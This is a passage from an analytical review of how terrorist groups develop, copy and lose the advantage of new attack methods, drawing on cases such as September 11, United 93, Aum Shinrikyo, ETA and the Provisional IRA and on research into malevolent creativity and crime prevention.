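The opposing view is that the attack was new in how it combined existing methods and in what the combination was for. Moghadam calls September 11 the first successful operation in which terrorists hijacked several aircraft and crashed them into targets on the ground. Earlier hijackers had mostly needed the aircraft intact, but the 2001 hijackers used them as weapons. Calling the attack old because hijacking was old is a little like calling Reis's fraud old because counterfeiting was, since both judgments go by the name of the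 method and ignore how it worked.

The Karachi and Algiers hijackings are harder to reconcile with the claim that the plan was original. If the reports about those hijackers' intentions are right, somebody had already thought of using a hijacked airliner as a weapon against a city, so the central idea was not historically new in Boden's sense. It may have been personally new to Mohammed, if he had not heard of the earlier plans. The complete arrangement, with several aircraft flown by the attackers' own pilots, still seems to have been historically new, as does its success.

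Boden's three kinds of creativity explain part of the disagreement. The plan is most obviously combinational, since it joined hijacking to suicide attack. The Counter Extremism Project's argument amounts to calling it exploratory, a very elaborate hijacking that stayed within the limits of existing practice. The plan could also be called transformational, because it made a different kind of attack possible by dropping an unwritten rule of hijacking. Under that rule the plane eventually landed, since hijackers needed a landing to exchange their hostages.

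But the Algiers hijackers had already dropped the rule in 1994, and the Karachi hijackers may have done so in 1986. The record better fits the view that others made the transformation and Al-Qaeda explored what it allowed, using more planes and trained pilots. Neither earlier plan reached its target, however, so the attack was newer to most airline crews and passengers than it was in the history of terrorism.

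## The stages by which a terrorist group develops a new method

Five years passed between Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's proposal to crash planes into American buildings and the September 11 attacks. Workplace psychologists, who study how companies develop new products, divide the time between an idea and its use into stages. Terrorism researchers have borrowed their models because, according to *Violent Innovation*, violent groups also must keep finding new ways to recruit members, raise money and plan attacks. Authors differ on the number of stages, but these six cover most of their lists.

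| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Dissatisfaction with the present method, or a new opportunity | A goal, and the limits a solution must respect |
| Gathering information | The goal, and the members' skills and contacts | Knowledge of earlier methods, targets and obstacles |
| Generating ideas | That knowledge | Several possible methods |
| Evaluating and selecting | The possible methods, and guesses about their costs and effects | One chosen method, or none |
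| Planning | The chosen method, money and people | A schedule, assigned tasks and perhaps a trial |
| Carrying out | The plan and the people trained for it | An attack, and lessons for the survivors |

### How secrecy and danger change the stages

Creative work starts with defining the problem. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues cite research in which people who were better at defining problems also scored higher on creativity tests, with an average correlation of 0.29. Rasmussen and Hafez (2010), in *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, report that experts at the 2010 workshop agreed that terrorist groups usually innovate to get round a security measure or a political setback. The PFLP's hijackings followed the defeat of the Arab armies in 1967, at a time when Israel had also curbed guerrilla raids across its borders. Wadie Haddad decided that operations against Israel were a "waste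 of time" and redefined the problem as how to capture the world's attention, which made an airliner a better target than a border post.

Gathering information is riskier for a terrorist than for an engineer, who can ring a supplier or hire a consultant. In *Islamic State Propaganda as a Precedent?*, Gill, Braddock and colleagues cite research on how Al-Qaeda spread knowledge through training camps, manuals and informal apprenticeships. All of these gave its enemies something to infiltrate or capture. Groups therefore depend heavily on what their members already know. At the workshop, Adam Dolnik, who wrote the first book on terrorist innovation, stressed how much can depend on the chance arrival of a recruit with a particular skill. Gary Ackerman agreed, adding that a scientist could turn to terrorism, though terrorists are unlikely to become scientists.

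*Between Creativity, Innovation and Terrorism Studies Part I* (Kfir, 2020) describes two ways of producing ideas. In "idea generation", people offer any idea, however outlandish, and nobody judges it. In "idea synthesis", they start from a clear account of the problem and look for fewer, better ideas. Secrecy probably favours synthesis, because everyone in an open brainstorm learns what the group is considering. Violent groups have an advantage at this stage because, as Ligon and colleagues note, they are less likely than other teams to see many of the constraints that limit new ideas.

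Most people are poor at picking out the best of their own ideas, and a clandestine group can't easily ask outsiders for help. In experiments, people who thought harder about what might go right or wrong ended up with better and more original ideas. A terrorist group has a strong reason to do this, since its members may lose their lives or their freedom if it chooses badly. Kfir thinks groups may prefer tried methods because they know that the state is stronger than they are and that a failed experiment could do them enormous harm.

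A company normally tests a new product during planning, but a terrorist group's test may itself be an attack, like Ramzi Yousef's bombing of a Philippine Airlines flight. Such a test may alert the police before the main operation, but Rasmussen and Hafez warn security services not to take failed attempts lightly, because a group that survives one can learn from it.

### What sparks an idea and what carries it through

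In *Malevolent creativity in terrorist organizations* (2013), Gill, Horgan, Hunter and Cushenbery pointed out that researchers had studied imitation among terrorist groups much more thoroughly than invention. They asked what sparks creativity in a group and which traits make a group more inventive, and drew their answers from workplace psychology and past cases of terrorism.

In *Literature Review*, Barnett, Maher and Winter (2021) divide the sparks for innovation in a group's surroundings into distal and proximate ones. Distal sparks are the root causes of a conflict, while proximate sparks are more immediate, such as a new security measure that a group wants to get round. The same measure can also make innovation harder. Al-Qaeda sought fairly sophisticated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the 1990s. After 2001, pressure from governments forced it to decentralise,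 and its cells and affiliates turned to cruder devices and smaller goals.

Gill and other colleagues later found something similar in the propaganda of Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of Syria and Iraq in the mid-2010s. When social media companies acted against the group's accounts, its supporters moved to the messaging service Telegram and coordinated their posts from there. But the group was also under military pressure, and in 2016 some of its major videos contained editing mistakes that had once been very rare.

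Leaders inside the group define problems, provide money, promote other people's ideas and give subordinates room to work. One of the clearest findings from workplace research is that leaders of creative work need technical expertise, partly to judge what their followers can do. The 2013 article's example is Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, who was keen on technology and personally directed Al-Qaeda's pursuit of unconventional weapons. He is an awkward example because, although his expertise may have got the project started, Al-Qaeda never carried out a major attack with such weapons.

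Expertise matters among followers too. Gill and colleagues report that most research finds experienced people more inventive than newcomers, though people often suppose the opposite because newcomers haven't yet learned the usual way of doing things. They add that some researchers think it takes ten years in a field to make an important contribution, and few terrorists can count on that long. Islamic State avoided the wait by recruiting people who had already worked for news channels and technology companies.

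Teams help innovation because members bring different knowledge and have to explain the problem to one another. Trust and cohesion also help, although inventive people tend to quarrel with colleagues or withdraw from them. A small cell of old friends is likely to be cohesive but to lack varied knowledge. Flexible organisations produce more ideas than bureaucratic ones, but a group with too little structure struggles to evaluate its ideas or put them into practice. Money and size make innovation easier, though a large organisation can lose focus or avoid changes that would disturb its suppliers.

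The framework is useful as a checklist, but it is hard to test. It has so many factors that an analyst can explain almost any outcome afterwards, for example by crediting a rich, strict group's innovation to its resources and a poor, loose group's to its flexibility. Many of the factors also come from studies of companies. Ackerman warned the workshop that such concepts may not transfer, because terrorists don't always have a single clear aim such as profit.

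### From a harmful idea to a harmful act

Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues call the process from having a harmful idea to acting on it a "malevolent idea journey", and they want psychologists to study the later stages that most experiments leave out. Researchers who study the equivalent journey in companies estimate that 70% to 90% of creative ideas never become reality, and they want to help good ideas through it. The aim with harmful ideas is to stop them, so it matters where they usually stall.

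One neglected stage is endorsement, in which other people approve of an idea. A plan that needs money or helpers usually requires it, though a lone employee who wants to sabotage a colleague's files can act without it. Active support may not be necessary, since some people go ahead simply because nobody objects.

To support their argument, Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues published results from four previously unreported datasets. In the first, 160 people thought of creative ways to take revenge, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to act on them in ten situations. The average rating was highest when the wrongdoer had hurt their friends or family (4.11) and lowest when the situation threatened their view of the world (2.43). People who scored higher on the revenge test gave slightly higher ratings when they were far from the wrongdoer or would face no consequences. Aggressive people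 gave higher ratings when they were angry or had an audience. All these correlations were below 0.25. Many terrorists say they act because their view of the world is threatened, so the low rating for that situation is a reason not to apply the results to them.

In the second study, a pilot on endorsement, 21 people rated 46 pairs of aggressive acts, each pair made up of an ordinary version and an inventive one. Their ratings of physical and mental harm did not differ significantly between the two versions. But they found the inventive versions funnier, thought their short-term consequences less severe, and were more willing to endorse them and share them on social media. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers have begun a larger study.

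In the third set of data, the researchers gave participants the usual revenge test and then asked whether they would carry out their ideas in real life. In one sample of 107 people, 18.7% said yes, and in another of 79, 7.1% did. In the first sample, the people who said no had scored higher on the test than those who said yes, so some of the most inventive participants were apparently just enjoying the exercise. A yes or no answer is a crude measure, though, and people may not admit to an experimenter that they would take revenge.

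In the fourth, test scores did not correlate significantly with self-reported misconduct at high school (0.11) or in the past month (0.10). But people who admitted to crimes such as theft or selling drugs had somewhat more harmful ideas (0.24).

Other laboratory work supports this. In three studies by another team, participants devised ways to tarnish the image of a rival university. The correlation between how creative their ideas were and how much they wanted to carry them out ranged from −0.10 to 0.29. In another study, police officers who worked in a maximum-security prison did better on a malevolent creativity test than the prisoners, perhaps because they had spent years watching what prisoners did. Tasks like these, which involve things like disputes with neighbours and student pranks, leave out the planning, cost and danger that a terrorist group spends most of its time dealing with.

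Hunter, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Malevolent Creativity and Malevolent Innovation*, draw on historical cases of terrorism and distinguish a group's willingness to carry out an idea from its ability to do so. Deference to authority and a belief that the act is necessary increase willingness, while expertise and useful contacts increase ability.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was very willing to innovate. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first sought acceptance through elections, and Aum began pursuing weapons after he failed. But the sect defined its problem vaguely. A group that wants its prisoners released can judge a method by whether it would free them, but Aum taught that killing people raised them to a "higher spiritual plane", which gave its members no practical standard for comparing weapons. Dolnik used groups like this to question the view that terrorists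 innovate mainly to solve problems. He argued that some have leaders who want a spectacular weapon for what it expresses.

At the next two stages Aum had unusual advantages. Dolnik argues that its legal status in Japan as a recognised religious organisation, its ideology and Asahara's megalomania all helped it develop its weapons. It was also rich. It set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, trace its attempts to make both kinds of weapon, and Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a state.

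Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, its first attacks, in 1990, were harmless and nobody noticed them. The cult switched to another biological agent and attacked again in 1993, but still injured no one. Bleek concludes that these repeated failures did not dissuade it. In a company, someone would probably have cancelled the project or asked what the team was missing. Asahara demanded the weapons and also had religious authority over the people making them, so it must have been hard for anyone to tell him that an idea had failed.

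Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of Aum's programme, thought it lacked practical experience. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that such work requires "a hands-on feel". This fits the research on expertise. Although Aum could pay for a laboratory within months, its members could not do years of relevant work that quickly.

Aum had more success with chemical weapons. After using them in some earlier attacks, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured. The attack frightened people around the world, but if the aim was mass killing, it was a poor result for at least five years of work. Rasmussen and Hafez count a weapon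 as one of "mass effect" if it kills at least 1,000 people or causes enough disruption or fear. The Tokyo attack meets only the second criterion.

### Skipped and improvised stages

Aum went through the stages in roughly the expected order, but the Basque separatist group ETA did not when it killed Spain's prime minister, Luis Carrero Blanco, in Madrid in December 1973. The plan began when ETA learned that he took the same route to Mass every day. ETA first meant to kidnap him, possibly to exchange him for prisoners, and then considered shooting him, but found both plans impractical. Someone then recalled that ten ETA members had tunnelled out of a prison in 1969. The group rented a flat that happened to be available beside the route, dug a tunnel under the street and placed a bomb in it. About 30 members were involved over several months, and they made blunders such as leaving weapons in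 bars. The plan succeeded partly because the police were careless too.

Leaders don't always make the selection either. Field (2017) found in *The Hollow Hierarchy* that local members of the Provisional IRA made important operational choices with little input from their seniors, even after reforms meant to control them. *The slow route to victory*, a thesis on how terrorist groups change strategy, proposes four stages based on such groups themselves: evaluation, formulation, adoption and implementation. Many people take part in the first two, while leaders matter more in the last two. This division of roles fits September 11 fairly well, since Mohammed was an outsider when he formulated the plan and bin Laden later adopted it. It fits the Provisional IRA less well, at least for individual operations.

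Researchers can seldom watch a terrorist group at work, so they don't know how often groups depart from these stages. They rely on memoirs, trials, captured papers and interviews with prisoners. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on former insiders for its account of the cult's difficulties, and some of them were on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Such prisoners may know a great deal, but they also have reasons to play down their own part. *Tactical Innovation and the Provisional Irish Republican Army* (Gill, 2017) instead gives a timeline of that group's most radical changes in bomb-making and what drove them, but a timeline of this kind leaves out the ideas the group rejected.

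Memoirs can also make an improvised attack look planned. In its book about the killing of Carrero Blanco, ETA described the attack as a strategic innovation. But the two specialists who studied the case for the 2010 workshop called him a "target of opportunity" and found that ETA had not fully considered the strategic impact of killing him.

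## Why some terrorist groups innovate and most imitate

Most terrorist groups use methods that they or others have used before. The Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari wrote in 1999 that terrorism had barely changed in a century, and "virtually not at all during the last 25 years". Gill and colleagues cite this alongside a similar judgment by Hoffman. In *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns*, Dolnik (2006) reviewed chronologies of every recorded terrorist incident since 1945 and reached much the same view. Groups had become better at using the weapons they had, but very few had found new ones.

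### The appeal of a familiar method

New methods often fail. Most groups have suffered serious setbacks even with simple weapons, and a complicated weapon is more likely to go wrong. It also costs more. Dolnik reports that Aum Shinrikyo spent about $30 million on its sarin programme. The September 11 attacks cost Al-Qaeda at most $500,000, and he estimates that none of its other operations cost more than $25,000. He thinks Aum would have killed far more people if it had put the same money and effort into simpler weapons.

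Failure can also embarrass or destroy a group. The Greek left-wing group 17 November relied on the same .45 calibre pistol throughout its 27 years. According to Dolnik, its members worried that an unfamiliar weapon would malfunction in public or kill bystanders. A bomb that went off by accident did eventually lead to the group's destruction.

Many groups also lack members with the skills to try new methods. The members of 17 November were part-timers whose jobs had nothing to do with weapons, while Peru's Maoist Shining Path recruited mainly peasants and social science students. Merari blamed rigid organisation for the lack of change. The historian J. Bowyer Bell thought underground groups hardly planned, because sustaining belief in the cause, surviving and carrying out operations took up all their time.

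A familiar method is usually good enough. For decades most terrorists wanted publicity, but not so many deaths that they would lose supporters or provoke a crushing response. When they escalated, they usually attacked more often or chose a wider range of targets. Most responded to better security at one target by looking for an easier one.

At the 2010 workshop, according to Rasmussen and Hafez, the political scientist Martha Crenshaw argued that terrorist innovation seems rare only because people make three mistakes. They don't count gradual adaptation as innovation, and they assume that innovation must make violence worse and must spread to other groups. She distinguished tactical innovation, such as a new weapon or type of target, from strategic innovation, which changes a group's objectives, and organisational innovation, which changes how it is structured or recruits.

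Whether the London bombings of July 2005 were innovative depends on the definition of innovation. Suicide bombing and simultaneous attacks were both familiar methods by then. But Al-Qaeda could no longer easily send its own people abroad and had turned to recruiting and training British citizens, which the workshop counted as an organisational innovation.

Dolnik counts copied methods as innovations, and by that standard nearly every long-lived group has innovated. His claim that terrorists are conservative is about what he calls radical innovation, a shift to a method unlike any the group has used. Crenshaw would probably agree that such shifts are uncommon.

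### Four groups compared

Dolnik wanted to explain why a few groups are so much more inventive than the rest. He chose three that he considered highly innovative and used 17 November as a conservative control. The first of the three was Aum. The second was the PFLP–General Command (PFLP-GC), a Palestinian group under Ahmed Jibril that depended on state sponsors and found new ways of attacking airliners. The third was Riyadus-Salikhin, a Chechen Islamist group under Shamil Basayev, known for mass hostage-takings. Dolnik asked the same questions about each group and compared the answers, with these results among others:

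| | Aum Shinrikyo | PFLP-GC | Riyadus-Salikhin | 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40,000 | 500 | Several hundred | 18 |
| Years of existence | 8 | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Resources | Unrivalled | Very high | Very high | Very low |
| Security measures against its methods | Low | High | High | Low |
| Relations with similar groups | Rivalry | Extreme rivalry | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| Inventiveness in tactics | Low | Very high | Very high | Low |
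| Inventiveness in technology | Extremely high | Very high | Low | Very low |

He set out to test ten possible causes of innovation, though his final chapter discusses eleven. Most explained some of the groups but not others. For example, the PFLP-GC and Riyadus-Salikhin changed their methods to get past security measures, and 17 November, which faced few, hardly changed. But security measures don't explain Aum, which also faced few and was the most technologically ambitious of the groups.

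Resources matched the level of innovation in all four of Dolnik's cases, but not in other groups he looked at. In the early 1990s Shining Path had between $20 million and $100 million a year and remained conservative, while the Provisional IRA was inventive on $6 million to $10 million. Skilled people mattered more than money or the number of members. In 1985 the British Army estimated that the IRA's entire bombing campaign relied on four or five experts.

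Ideology was also partly linked to innovation. Groups with urgent goals were more likely to escalate, but they often did so by using the same methods more. Dolnik noticed that all three innovative groups had repeatedly changed their beliefs or strategy. Basayev, for example, had once protected Boris Yeltsin and later fought Russia in the name of global jihad. A willingness to kill indiscriminately did not predict inventiveness well. Shining Path and Algeria's Armed Islamic Group were among the deadliest groups in history but among the least innovative.

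Dolnik concluded that few of his variables could explain innovation on their own. The best single indicator was what he called an expressive attachment to a weapon, a tactic or innovation itself, meaning the group valued it for reasons beyond its usefulness. Asahara was fascinated by futuristic weapons, and both he and Jibril saw themselves as inventors and claimed patents. In Dolnik's view, a group facing new security measures or a strong rival will innovate radically only if it also has such an attachment. Otherwise it will adjust its existing methods.

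This explanation is partly circular. Saying that Jibril's group innovated because he was attached to innovation is close to saying that it innovated because it wanted to. 17 November was also attached to a weapon, the pistol it used for 27 years, so attachment predicts innovation only when a group is attached to something it doesn't yet have. Such an attachment could still be a useful warning sign if it appeared before the new weapon did, and Dolnik expects it to show in leaders' speeches and writings.

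Some of his other ratings are loose. He describes 17 November as having an undisputed leader when discussing group structure, but as making decisions democratically when discussing openness to new ideas. He rates Aum's openness as high even though it suppressed dissent, apparently because it tolerated failure and danger. Another researcher could have rated several of these differently.

### Seven innovations and their triggers

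The 2010 workshop started instead with attacks already considered important. Rasmussen and Hafez chose seven: the PFLP's hijackings of 1968–70, ETA's killing of Carrero Blanco in 1973, the IRA's attempt to kill Margaret Thatcher at Brighton in 1984, the Tokyo sarin attack and the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, September 11, and the London bombings. Two experts studied each case independently, except the Tokyo attack, which had one.

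Almost all the participants agreed that groups had innovated in response to something the state had done. The IRA had been defeated over the hunger strikes, ETA was suffering under Franco's repression, and the American far right was angry about gun control. They also agreed that an ideology had justified each struggle. Crenshaw added that an opportunity, such as a new technology, can prompt innovation too.

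The experts gave little weight to state sponsors, safe havens or competition between groups, which had helped in some cases but were not necessary. In their summary, they describe the innovating organisation as large and wealthy in every case except ETA's. This is hard to reconcile with the Oklahoma City bombing, which most accounts attribute to Timothy McVeigh acting more or less alone. The four men who bombed London don't fit the description either, unless Al-Qaeda's resources are counted as theirs.

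They were pessimistic about prediction. They thought police or intelligence work could have produced a warning in five of the seven cases. The most common clues were leaders' threats and a group's earlier attempts, but some of the signs made sense only afterwards. Old methods can be combined in so many ways that nobody can draw up a general list of signs of the next innovation. Dolnik is more hopeful in his thesis, since he believes that groups likely to seek weapons of mass killing have a rare mix of traits that analysts could recognise. The two views are compatible, because an analyst might spot a group that is likely to try something new without knowing what it will try.

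All seven cases were chosen because innovation had happened. Rasmussen and Hafez acknowledge that the causes they identified could be just as common among groups that never innovated. Many groups have faced repression, held a militant ideology and had a determined leader. Without comparable groups that kept their old methods, or tried new ones and failed, the workshop could suggest causes but not test them. Its organisers described the project as building a theory.

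### When limits help and when they hurt

Logan and colleagues used many more cases, drawing on a large sample of attacks that coders had rated for novelty and relevance. They separated constraints that come from within the group from those that come from its surroundings, and concluded that internal constraints motivate groups to use novel tactics. Both kinds could also lead to failure.

Dolnik gives examples of shortages that had this effect. Kenya's Mau Mau rebels made their own crude guns in the 1950s because they could not get modern ones. Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers used chlorine gas in 1990 after losing several arms shipments. They did so out of desperation, though people tend to see such a weapon as an escalation. Their case also shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of constraint, since their enemy had caused the shortage by seizing their ammunition.

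This seems to contradict the workshop's finding that innovators are usually rich. Both could be true if a shortage gives a group a reason to try something new, while money and skill make it more likely to succeed. The workshop looked mainly at spectacular attacks that worked, so it would have missed most of the poor groups whose experiments failed. Logan and colleagues' sample should contain more of these groups. However, ratings of attacks can't directly show why a group chose a method, so the claim about motivation is less secure than the link between constraints and novelty.

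### Exploring and exploiting

Organisation theorists distinguish exploration, which is looking for new methods, from exploitation, which is getting better at old ones. The two compete for time and money. Firms need both, because exploration alone leaves many ideas half-finished and exploitation alone perfects a method that may stop working. Jones's *Al-Qaeda's Innovative Improvisers* (2006) applies the distinction to Al-Qaeda after it lost its Afghan base in late 2001 and broke up into a looser network.

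Jones argued that the change should have made the network better at exploring. Local cells no longer had to submit proposals to a council in Afghanistan, and they could work with other groups and with people they barely knew. For example, a Saudi named Zuhayr al-Thubayti told Moroccan police that Al-Qaeda had rejected him for foreign missions because of poor training results. By 2002 he was leading his own plot against American and British ships near Gibraltar.

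But al-Thubayti's plot failed, and Jones expected dispersed groups to be worse at exploitation. The Afghan camps had given recruits standard training, selected only the best (perhaps 10% to 30%) for operations, and recorded what worked. The men who bombed Casablanca in May 2003 had trained on weekend camping trips. They aimed for five simultaneous explosions, Al-Qaeda's trademark, but only one caused mass casualties, and one bomber may have got lost and attacked the wrong place. Jones called such people "innovative improvisers", with many ideas but little professionalism.

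The same trade-off helps explain why imitation is common. A small group with little time can either become competent at one method or experiment with several, and the first is usually safer.

Jones described the argument as largely theoretical, and the examples can be read in more than one way. Jones counts the London bombings as a case of local initiative, but the workshop treated them as an innovation by Al-Qaeda, which had trained the bombers. They were also far from amateurish, killing 52 people. Al-Qaeda's own writings on decentralisation don't settle the matter either. *Considering Al-Qa'ida's Innovation Doctrine* (2013) compared two of the movement's strategy texts with examples of what its groups did, and advised against assuming that the groups followed the texts as written.

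### How methods spread

Some methods are easier to copy than others. Gill and colleagues describe a study of terrorism between 1968 and 1974 that found bombings, kidnappings and hijackings spread across borders much more readily than assassinations and raids. Another study, of 1,101 attempted hijackings, found that copying significantly raised the hijacking rate. Several scholars of suicide bombing conclude that groups copy it mainly when they think it has succeeded elsewhere.

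The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that groups wanting to copy suicide terrorism also needed links to groups that already used it and an organisation capable of adopting it. In Gill and colleagues' summary, a willing group that lacks either is unlikely to keep up a campaign. Imitation therefore requires some of the abilities that people associate with innovation.

The history of training supports Horowitz's argument about links between groups. Dolnik traces Hamas's suicide bombings to the instruction that exiled Palestinian militants received from Hezbollah in Lebanon in 1992–93. The IRA trained ETA members in 1971 in exchange for 50 revolvers. Copying from a distance works less well. A manual by Jemaah Islamiyah, a Southeast Asian jihadist group, misidentified the chemical that killed people on the Tokyo underground.

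Technology can make links less important. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that cheap, accessible and easily modified technologies have repeatedly shifted power from states to violent groups. Her historical examples are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle, and she extends the argument to drones and robotics. A weapon that anyone can buy and use removes much of the need for a teacher. Jones was more doubtful that information alone would be enough, because the internet can pass on written instructions much more easily than practical skill. Availability may not fully explain even the use of dynamite, since Dolnik notes that the first groups to use it, including the Russian revolutionaries of Narodnaya Volya, practically worshipped it.

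### Leaders, age and rivals

Researchers agree that leaders matter but disagree about how. Dolnik found that radical innovation came almost entirely from the top and didn't require leaders to welcome suggestions. Many of the workshop's experts favoured central decisions with local execution, while Jones expected more ideas from a network with weak central control. These positions may describe different kinds of innovation. A single leader can commit a fortune to one risky weapon, as Asahara did, whereas independent units are better placed to produce many small variations, as the IRA's did. All four of Dolnik's groups, including 17 November, had an undisputed leader, so the innovators stood out because their leaders wanted something new.

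The evidence on age is just as mixed, and the workshop did not settle the question. Older groups might innovate more because they have had longer to learn, but the terrorism scholar Jonathan Tucker expected the opposite because he thought entrepreneurial leaders were more likely to appear in small, new groups. Dolnik found no relationship, since all four of his groups reached their peak ability fairly early. Shining Path prepared for more than ten years before its first attack and still stayed conservative.

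Of the proposed explanations, competition between groups has the best single example. After suicide bombing had made Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad more popular, the secular Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades adopted it in 2002 and later began to use women as bombers. Hamas, which had refused female volunteers on religious grounds for almost ten years, soon did the same. Rivalry clearly drove these changes, although most of them were imitations. Among Dolnik's four groups, rivalry explained inventiveness only in the PFLP-GC. At the workshop, both experts on the PFLP thought rivalry had encouraged its hijackings, but the participants as a whole gave competition little weight.

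Dolnik's four groups and the workshop's seven attacks make only ten separate cases, because both sets include Aum. Dolnik was also the workshop's only expert on Aum, so the agreement between the two studies about that group largely reflects one person's judgment. With so few cases and so many possible causes, one more group could change the conclusions about age or rivalry. The workshop's participants recommended studying innovations that failed or that nobody copied, which would show what stops new methods as well as what leads to them.

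## How a new method loses its effect

A new method starts to lose its novelty and effect as soon as someone uses it, because using it reveals it to the people who want to stop the next attack. David Cropley and his co-authors call this loss "decay". Defenders have the same problem, because attackers can study a new lock or checkpoint once it is in place.

According to Barnett and colleagues, the 2008 paper on malevolent creativity suggested that novelty probably decays exponentially, losing the same fraction in each equal period. If half is gone after a week, three-quarters is gone after two. Novelty would follow this curve if everyone who hadn't heard of a method had the same chance of hearing about it each day, as with a story on the national news. A warning passed from person to person spreads slowly at first and then quickly, so a method could stay novel for some time and then lose its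 novelty fast. The exponential curve is a conjecture, and it describes only novelty. Barnett and colleagues add that a tactic can still work after it stops being novel if defenders don't act on what they have learned.

### The morning of September 11

United 93 is the standard example of a new method quickly losing its effect. *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, gives timings that show how much the people on each plane had time to learn.

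| Flight | Hijackers attacked | What people on board are known to have thought or learned | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | About 8:14 | Passengers in coach thought there was a medical emergency in first class | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | One passenger guessed that the hijackers meant to fly into a building | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | One passenger heard by phone, after 9:16, about the two earlier crashes | 9:37 |
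| United 93 | 9:28 | News of the New York attacks came up in at least five phone calls | 10:03 |

United 93 took off at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late. At 9:19 a United dispatcher, Ed Ballinger, began on his own initiative to warn his 16 transcontinental flights about cockpit intruders. His message reached United 93 at 9:24, and at 9:26 the puzzled pilot asked him to confirm it. The hijackers attacked at 9:28.

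The hijackers forced the passengers to the back of the plane, where at least ten passengers and two crew members shared information with people on the ground by phone. Callers said the hijackers knew about the calls and didn't seem to care. The commissioners suggest that the hijackers' pilot may not have realised the passengers were certain to hear about New York. According to one call, the passengers voted on whether to fight back. The passengers attacked at 9:57, 29 minutes after the hijacking began and 71 minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. The hijackers crashed the plane about 20 minutes by air from Washington.

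The news from New York changed which response was best. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten hostages survive an ordinary hijacking, and that only two in ten would survive a fight with the hijackers. If *p* is the probability that the hijackers mean to crash the plane, a passenger who sits still survives with probability 0.9 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 0.2 when *p* is above about 0.78. Before September 11 hardly any passenger would have put *p* that high, but two crashes in one morning could persuade almost anyone to. Passengers who also wanted to protect people on the ground had reason to fight at a lower *p*.

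The other flights complicate this account. At 8:59, about four minutes before United 175 hit the second tower, a passenger on the plane told his mother that people on board were thinking of storming the cockpit. On American 77 a passenger learned of both crashes from her husband, but the Commission describes no revolt there. She may have been the only person on board who knew, and the call was cut off soon afterwards. On United 93 several people had the same news and enough time to discuss it. They also faced four hijackers instead of five, because an immigration inspector had turned away the man who was probably meant to be the fifth. The method failed on United 93 because enough people knew about it and had time to act together.

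### How each side's solution becomes the other's problem

*Malevolent Innovation* says that the passengers on United 93 responded "possibly quite creatively". The hijackers had designed their plan to overcome the defences of the time. The passengers' revolt was a competing solution because it created a problem that the plan had not solved.

Those defences suited older methods. The airlines' computerised screening picked out eight of the nineteen hijackers, and a check-in agent was suspicious of two more. Being selected affected only their checked bags, which in most cases staff kept off the plane until the passenger had boarded. Such a rule makes sense against someone who checks in a bomb and stays behind, but it doesn't stop people who intend to board. Under the official plan for a hijacking, fighter jets would follow five miles behind the aircraft and observe it. Planners assumed that the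 hijackers wouldn't try to hide the plane and that officials would have time to seek approval up two chains of command.

The criminologist Paul Ekblom has described this exchange in most detail. His *Gearing Up Against Crime* (1997), written for people who design things like cars, buildings and payment systems, argues that they are in an arms race with offenders. A typical round starts when a company sells a new product without considering how thieves might exploit it. Thieves then take advantage, in what he calls a "crime harvest", until the designers add a fix. Offenders eventually find a way round the fix, so Ekblom holds that any preventive measure is certain to become obsolete. He compares the process to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to keep running to stay in the same place.

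The two sides can reach a balance, in which preventers won't pay more to reduce crime further and offenders won't take more risk to increase it. But outside changes often upset it. Ekblom gives the example of small shops with staff behind a counter, which were nearly perfect at preventing theft and changed little for some decades. Then supermarkets let customers handle the goods, and theft rose without thieves having to invent anything. The owners put up with it for a while because they were selling so much. Later they brought in store detectives and electronic tags, and the contest resumed.

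Ekblom (2015), in *Terrorism*, extended the argument to political violence. He wrote that news of a surprise attack travels so fast that "silver bullets turn to lead". He also thinks terrorists adapt more persistently than ordinary criminals, who rarely move from an easy opportunity to a harder one. The arms race is therefore a limited account of crime in general. Reviews cited in his 1997 paper found that offenders blocked from one target only partly switch to others, so some crime prevention seems to work because offenders give up. The comparison with evolution is also limited, because animals can't plan for a predator's next adaptation, whereas a bank and a fraudster can each try to guess the other's next move. Ekblom admits that an evolutionary approach offers no clear way to predict in detail what terrorists will do.

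Many people think the race between offenders and those trying to stop them is getting faster. The Police Foundation's *Crime prevention must become a central, systematised feature of public policy* (2026) argues that new technology, social change and globalisation are leaving the police further behind. Ekblom predicted in 1997 that the internet would spread methods of offending and of prevention more quickly than ever. An article from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies calls knowledge of what works in crime prevention a "wasting asset". If that is right, an evaluation showing that a measure worked ten years ago is weak evidence that it still works.

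### The Provisional IRA and the British Army

The contest between the Provisional IRA and the British Army lasted for decades. When the army deployed to Northern Ireland in 1969, it was unprepared for the bombing campaign that followed. According to *The development of the British approach to improvised explosive device disposal* (2015), one or two men still dealt with each bomb by hand, much as soldiers had since the nineteenth century. Twenty members of bomb disposal teams died in the conflict, most in the early 1970s. The army learned from its losses and changed its approach during that decade. Bomb disposal then seems to have become safer, even as the bombers became more skilled.

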